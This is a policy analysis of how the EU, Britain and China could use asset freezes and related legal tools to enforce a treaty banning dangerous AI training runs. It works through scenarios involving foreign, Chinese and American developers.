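Financial sanctions are therefore one of the last steps before force, but the draft contains very little about them. A "call" for sanctions obliges nobody to impose any. The draft does not specify whose assets members should freeze, or what a target must do to get them back. It also forbids members to retaliate against measured protective actions, but not against the sanctions that come first, although one extra sentence could fix that. On a literal reading, a state that froze a developer's money would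 have less protection from reprisals than one that bombed the developer's data centre.

The consensus rule is harder to fix. The United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory, and without one the other members might never be able to prove their case.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) also borrowed principles from the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention for a moratorium on dangerous AI. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets bodies made up of its members recommend measures against a violator and refer grave cases to the United Nations, but it leaves sanctions to governments. An AI agreement like this would depend for sanctions on the existing laws of the EU, Britain and China.

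*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a treaty on superintelligence would probably need little enforcement. If political leaders understood that a race could end in disaster even for the winner, each would have reason to keep the treaty as long as the others did, and fear of the resulting conflict might be enough to deter cheating. This argument is reasonable for governments that agree on the danger, but weaker for a company whose founders believe they can build superintelligence safely or a government that thinks the danger is exaggerated. Sanctions would probably be needed mostly against those two.

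### The EU's chemical weapons sanctions

The EU already punishes breaches of one arms control treaty with asset freezes. In March 2018 Russian military intelligence officers used a nerve agent in Salisbury, England, and that October the EU set up a sanctions regime against the making and use of chemical weapons anywhere. The Council of the EU's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2018/1544* (2018) takes its definition of chemical weapons from the Chemical Weapons Convention, so EU governments did not have to negotiate one. They can freeze the assets of anyone who develops or uses such weapons, or provides "financial, technical or material support". The EU named no targets when it set up the regime.

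An AI regime could copy all of this. It could define a forbidden training run by reference to the agreement, and the Council could adopt the regime before anyone had broken the rules. The words about financial support would be especially useful because they would let the EU list a developer's lenders, or the owner of a data centre the developer rents.

The regime has been slow, though. The Council of the EU's *Chemical weapons* (2019) announced the first listings, of nine people and one Syrian research centre, in January 2019, more than ten months after the Salisbury attack. The legal framework did not exist for about the first seven of those months. Listing also took months in a later case, when the framework was already in place. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which monitors the treaty, confirmed in November 2024 and again in February 2025 that samples from the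 front line in Ukraine contained CS, a riot control gas that the treaty forbids as a weapon of war. The Council of the EU's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/960* (2025) listed three Russian military bodies on 20 May, six months after the first report and three after the second.

The EU's chemical weapons sanctions regime has also lasted. In October 2026 the EU extended it to October 2031, although the listings must still be renewed every year, according to The Brussels Times' *EU extends sanctions targeting chemical weapons as critical framework set to 2031* (2026). The regime covers 31 people and six organisations. The Brussels Times' *Nine nations pledge alignment with EU's extended chemical weapons sanctions* (2026) reports that nine other European countries, including Norway and Ukraine, have aligned themselves with the extension. On 1 December the EU renewed its human rights sanctions,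 which also target conduct anywhere in the world, for five years, according to the Council of the EU's *Human Rights* (2026).

All of these chemical weapons cases were politically easy. No member state had a commercial reason to protect a Russian military laboratory, and the laboratory had no loan from a French bank that sanctions could cut off. The regime shows that the EU can enforce a treaty rule by freezing assets, but it is poor evidence of how 27 governments would treat a large company with European customers.

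### What British, Chinese and international law would allow

Britain would have the least legal work to do. Its *Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Act 2018* lets ministers impose sanctions to comply with a UN obligation or "any other international obligation", which means one created by any international agreement. An AI treaty would meet this condition if it required its members to sanction violators, but probably not if it only called for sanctions, as the draft by Scher and colleagues does. The Act also allows sanctions in the interests of national security or of international peace and security, or to further any foreign policy objective of the government. Britain could use one of these grounds even if it had never joined the agreement.

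Britain could also act quickly. Ministers signed *The Global Irregular Migration and Trafficking in Persons Sanctions Regulations 2025* (2025) on 21 July 2025. The regulations took effect two days later, and Parliament had 28 days to approve them. The preparation took much longer, as the government had announced the plan that January. Under an urgent procedure, ministers can also copy a listing by the EU, the United States, Canada or Australia for 56 days, then extend it for another 56, while they gather their own evidence.

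China's closest equivalent is Article 33 of its Foreign Relations Law. Chambers explains that it allows measures against acts that violate international law or fundamental norms and endanger China's sovereignty, security or development interests. A breach of an AI treaty would therefore count only if it also threatened China, but Beijing could easily claim that a dangerous training run did. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law and its 2025 regulations would then allow China to freeze the violator's assets. China also carries out UN Security Council sanctions, but China and the United States can each veto those.

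International law adds some limits of its own. A state needs no justification for an unfriendly act that breaks no obligation, such as refusing a visa or telling its banks to stop lending to a foreign company where no treaty protects the loan. Lawyers call this retorsion. A countermeasure is an act that would normally be illegal, for example because it violates an investment treaty, but that becomes lawful as a response to another state's earlier breach. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the usual conditions in 2001:

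- the other state must actually have broken an obligation, and the responding state must first call on it to comply;
- the response must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible;
- its purpose must be to bring the other state back into compliance, and it must stop when that happens;
- the responding state must normally give notice and offer to negotiate, though it may take urgent steps to protect its rights.

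An asset freeze fits these conditions better than a fine or a confiscation because a government can lift it. A state that the breach has not injured has a weaker claim to take countermeasures, and lawyers disagree about how far it may go. Disarmament treaties are a partial exception, since one member's breach can undermine the other members' reason for restraint. A ban on superintelligence would probably work the same way.

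Countermeasures are directed at states, and a treaty does not normally bind companies directly. Scher and colleagues deal with this by requiring each member to prevent prohibited research by anyone in its territory, so a government that let a company cheat would itself be in breach. A state that never joined the agreement cannot breach it, so other countries could not use the treaty to justify an illegal measure against that state. They could still respond with retorsion or go to the Security Council.

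### Proof before sanctions

None of these measures should begin until somebody can prove the violation. A mistaken asset freeze could ruin an honest company, and a company's government could easily dismiss a freeze based on secret evidence as protectionism.

In the chemical weapons case, inspectors had samples that a laboratory could test. An illegal training run leaves less evidence. Scher and colleagues would look for it with tracked chips, power consumption data, whistleblowers, satellites and inspections. Any one of these can mislead by itself. A building that draws 200 megawatts may be training a new model, or it may be running an old one for millions of users, which the draft allows.

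The draft would also let the United States and China see everything that the agreement's technical body collected, while inspectors would pass on to the Executive Council only what was pertinent and keep the rest confidential. The EU and Britain might therefore learn that a company was guilty without seeing the evidence. That is a serious problem for the EU, which has to state its grounds for every listing and may have to defend them in the General Court. Britain needs only reasonable grounds to suspect, and China does not have to persuade a court. An agreement meant to lead to European sanctions should require the inspectors to publish a finding detailed enough for a judge to use.

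A freeze may also come too late to stop a forbidden training run. If the run takes three months and the EU needs three months to act after the proof, as it did in 2025, the model will be finished before the EU freezes the first account. A freeze can still make it harder to pay for the next data centre or to sell the model.

In each of the following cases, there is proof of a violation, and the question is whether anyone could respond financially. The four tests are legal power, staff and information, financial reach, and the ability to make a decision and stick to it.

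### A company that borrows abroad

In the first case, the violator is a developer in a middle-sized country outside the EU. The developer borrows from foreign banks and imports its chips, and the United States neither helps nor interferes.

| | EU | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal trigger | A new regime, then a unanimous listing | National security or foreign policy | A threat to China's security |
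| Time to decide | About three months, or longer without a regime | Days | Days |
| Financial exposure | High | Moderate | Depends on Chinese loans |
| Likely retaliation | Mild, unless Europe needs the country's exports | Mild | Mild |
| Verdict alone | Credible | Useful, but the company can find other lenders | Credible if China is a lender |

Big loans of this kind are the easiest case for enforcement. Large banks make most of them and are named in the contracts, so the authorities would know which banks to watch. The EU's uneven enforcement would matter less than usual, because a large European bank would be unlikely to pay a listed borrower openly.

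To see how much money each power could stop, suppose the company has arranged to borrow $4 billion for a data centre, and every lender has paid out half its share. The numbers here are invented.

| Lender | Still to lend | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Banks in France and Germany | $600 million | EU |
| London branch of a French bank | $200 million | EU or Britain |
| British banks | $300 million | Britain |
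| Chinese state bank | $400 million | China |
| Emirati bank | $300 million | None of the three |
| Bank in the company's own country | $200 million | None of the three |

The EU could stop $800 million, or 40 percent of the money still to come. Britain could stop $500 million and China $400 million. The EU and Britain together could stop $1.1 billion, not $1.3 billion, because both have authority over the French bank's London branch. All three together could stop $1.5 billion, or 75 percent.

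The loan's currency can change these sums. If the loan is in euros, the Emirati bank's payments would normally pass through a bank in the euro area, and the EU's share would rise from $800 million to $1.1 billion. If the loan is in dollars, the payments would pass through New York, where only the US government could be sure of stopping them.

Delay changes them more. If the company draws $250 million a month and the EU takes three months to act, only $1.25 billion remains, and the EU's 40 percent share falls to $500 million. A company that expects sanctions may ask for all the remaining money at once, if the contract allows. The $2 billion it has already received is out of reach because it has been spent on concrete, cables and chips. The chemical weapons regime even allows a listed borrower to keep paying its old debts with a government's approval, if the money does not go to another listed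 party, and European banks would want the same rule here.

The contract may also give the lenders more power than any one government has. Suppose lenders holding two-thirds of the loan can cancel all of it if the borrower comes under sanctions. Lenders under EU and British authority hold 55 percent, which is not enough. If Beijing tells the Chinese bank, which holds 20 percent, to join them, they have 75 percent and can cancel the whole loan, including the Emirati and local shares.

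Together, the EU, Britain and China could probably stop the building work, at least for a while. The company's best hope would be a rich government or investment fund willing to lend the missing money at a higher interest rate. Its other hope would be a veto in the EU's Council. One member state's veto would be enough, and a country that supplied that state with gas or employed many of its workers might be able to get it. That would leave Britain and China to act on their $900 million.

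### A leading Chinese developer

Next, suppose a leading Chinese company trains a forbidden model. The answer depends almost entirely on whether Beijing wants to stop it.

| | EU | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal trigger | A new regime, then a unanimous listing | National security or foreign policy | Domestic law, since its sanctions laws target foreigners |
| Time to decide | Months, with a serious risk of a veto | Days in law, longer in politics | Days, if it wants to act |
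| Financial exposure | Low | Low | Nearly total |
| Likely retaliation | Severe | Severe | None |
| Verdict alone | Could raise costs | Mostly symbolic | Could stop the company |

A large Chinese developer can raise money from Chinese investors, state banks and a parent company's profits, in a currency that moves through Chinese banks. Hong Kong would not apply European sanctions to it. Many Chinese models are free to download, so European users can run them without paying the developer. The EU and Britain could freeze any European accounts and subsidiaries it had, and ban their own banks from lending to it. These measures would be a nuisance to a developer planning to expand abroad, but would otherwise have little effect.

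The harm to Europe could be much greater. China could withhold rare earths or components, as it has done before. It could also use its April 2026 decrees to punish banks that obeyed the European sanctions.

If China had joined an agreement that provided for such sanctions, its blocking rules would not apply, and it could hardly claim under Decree 835 that a sanction it had agreed to violated international law. This is a strong reason to name sanctions expressly in the treaty. China could still retaliate, for example by delaying a shipment of magnets and giving another reason for the delay.

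European finance might be more effective outside China. Bessent told CNBC that Nvidia's second-tier H200 is the best chip China can buy with a licence, AsiaOne reported. In November the US Commerce Department also moved to restrict Chinese companies' use of chips in overseas data centres, where they can rent computing power. A data centre in Malaysia or the Gulf may well have borrowed from European banks and may have other customers to lose. If the forbidden run took place there, the EU could threaten to list the data centre's owner for "technical or material support" and treat the owner much like the borrower in the first case. The developer could then move its work to China, if it had enough chips there.

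China could stop the developer completely without help from the EU or Britain. A call from a regulator would end the developer's bank loans, and a police order would end the training. The EU and Britain would be useful mainly for giving China evidence and making sure the developer could not carry on through foreign subsidiaries. Without China's help, even a joint EU and British freeze would probably fail to change the developer's plans.

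### A leading American developer

In the last case, the violator is an American company and the US government opposes any sanctions, perhaps because it has left the agreement or denies that the company broke it.

| | EU | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal trigger | A new regime, then a unanimous listing | National security or foreign policy | A threat to China's security |
| Time to decide | Months, if it ever agreed | Days in law, but ministers would be very reluctant | Days |
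| Financial exposure | European customers and some lenders | Offices, staff and some lenders | Very low |
| Likely retaliation | Tariffs, sanctions and threats to defence ties | The same, plus intelligence ties | Tariffs and tighter chip controls |
| Verdict alone | Could cut revenue, but is unlikely to try | Very unlikely to try | Has little to take away |

The company raises dollars from American investors and keeps them in American banks, where no foreign freeze applies. But it also earns money in Europe, and an EU asset freeze could cost it a good deal of revenue by forbidding European businesses to pay it. The freeze would also force those businesses to stop using a service that many may have built into their daily work. The carmakers that needed Yangjie's chips got an exception within weeks, and a hospital or bank that depended on the company's models would surely ask for one too.

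European banks also help finance American data centres, and would have to choose between obeying a European order to stop and keeping their access to dollars. Total faced a similar choice over Iran in 2018 and chose to keep its access to dollars, although EU law required the opposite. But European authorities can punish a bank for paying a listed party much more easily than they could force Total to stay in Iran. Washington could respond by threatening the banks or European officials. In 2025 it sanctioned judges of the International Criminal Court over cases it opposed.

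The EU could respond to American threats with its Anti-Coercion Instrument, but this would probably take months. The original sanctions listing would still need approval from all 27 member governments, some of which rely on American troops, so unanimous approval seems unlikely.

Britain would have more leverage over some American developers than its financial exposure suggests. Google DeepMind, for example, has its headquarters in London. Freezing a British subsidiary's assets would stop it from paying staff and rent, which might interrupt real research, although the parent company could offer the researchers jobs in California. Britain would sacrifice its closest alliance by imposing a freeze, so only a government that feared an imminent disaster would be likely to try.

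China could quickly add the developer to its countermeasure list. However, the leading American developers do not offer their chatbots in China, and they would lose nothing if China froze an empty account. China's real leverage over the United States is its control of rare earths, but restricting their export would hurt American industry in general, not just the violator.

Together, the EU, Britain and China could close several large markets to the company and deny it a fair amount of credit. They still could not cut off its access to dollars, and they would have to trust one another while the EU and China were putting each other's firms on sanctions lists. Some American investors might sell their shares in the company if they expected it to lose the European market, so the threat could put some pressure on it. But it would very probably not stop the training itself.

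### Money, chips and access to markets

The case for financial sanctions is strongest when a violator still has to build something. Large data centres cost billions of dollars, and lenders usually want years of reliable payments. A credible threat of sanctions could be enough to scare them off before construction starts. Banks already have screening staff and software, and governments already have the laws. A government can freeze the assets of just one company and its owners, and lift the freeze the day they comply. Even a freeze that failed would do less harm than an air strike on a data centre.

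The main weakness of financial enforcement is that a violation may need very little money. The draft by Scher and colleagues limits training to 10²⁴ FLOP. If a rented chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, a training run of that size takes about 700,000 chip-hours and costs roughly $1.4 million. A thousand such chips would finish it in 29 days. Plenty of companies could pay for that from their existing cash, and no bank would see the payment as unusual. A run a thousand times larger would cost about $1.4 billion at the same prices. Finance is therefore useful only against the largest violators, or against those who need to build computing facilities first.

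Both runs need chips, so Scher and colleagues rely mainly on finding and monitoring them. They would also ban exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement, and they treat sanctions as one of several standard forms of pressure. Freezing all of a company's foreign accounts would not stop it from training a model on chips it had already bought.

Few companies can supply the best chips or the machines that make them, so a buyer has much more trouble replacing those suppliers than replacing a lender. This gives Europe a way to apply pressure that its sanctions law does not. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the lithography machines used for the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government can refuse it an export licence without asking the 26 other EU governments. A refusal would probably hurt the Chinese developer more than any asset freeze the EU could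 agree on, though it would work slowly, because a missing machine means fewer chips years later. It would hardly affect the American developer unless the Dutch were ready to cut off the factories in Taiwan and elsewhere that supply the whole industry.

For the EU, restricting access to its market is a better way to put pressure on an American company than financial sanctions. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission require a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model without a vote by the member states on each case, so Hungary could not block the order. The Commission would have to show a breach of the Act or a serious risk from the model, since breaking an AI treaty is not a ground in itself. But a model trained in secret to forbidden levels of capability would give it plenty to investigate. Washington would retaliate against this as well, though it would find it harder to present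 the order as an attack on American property.
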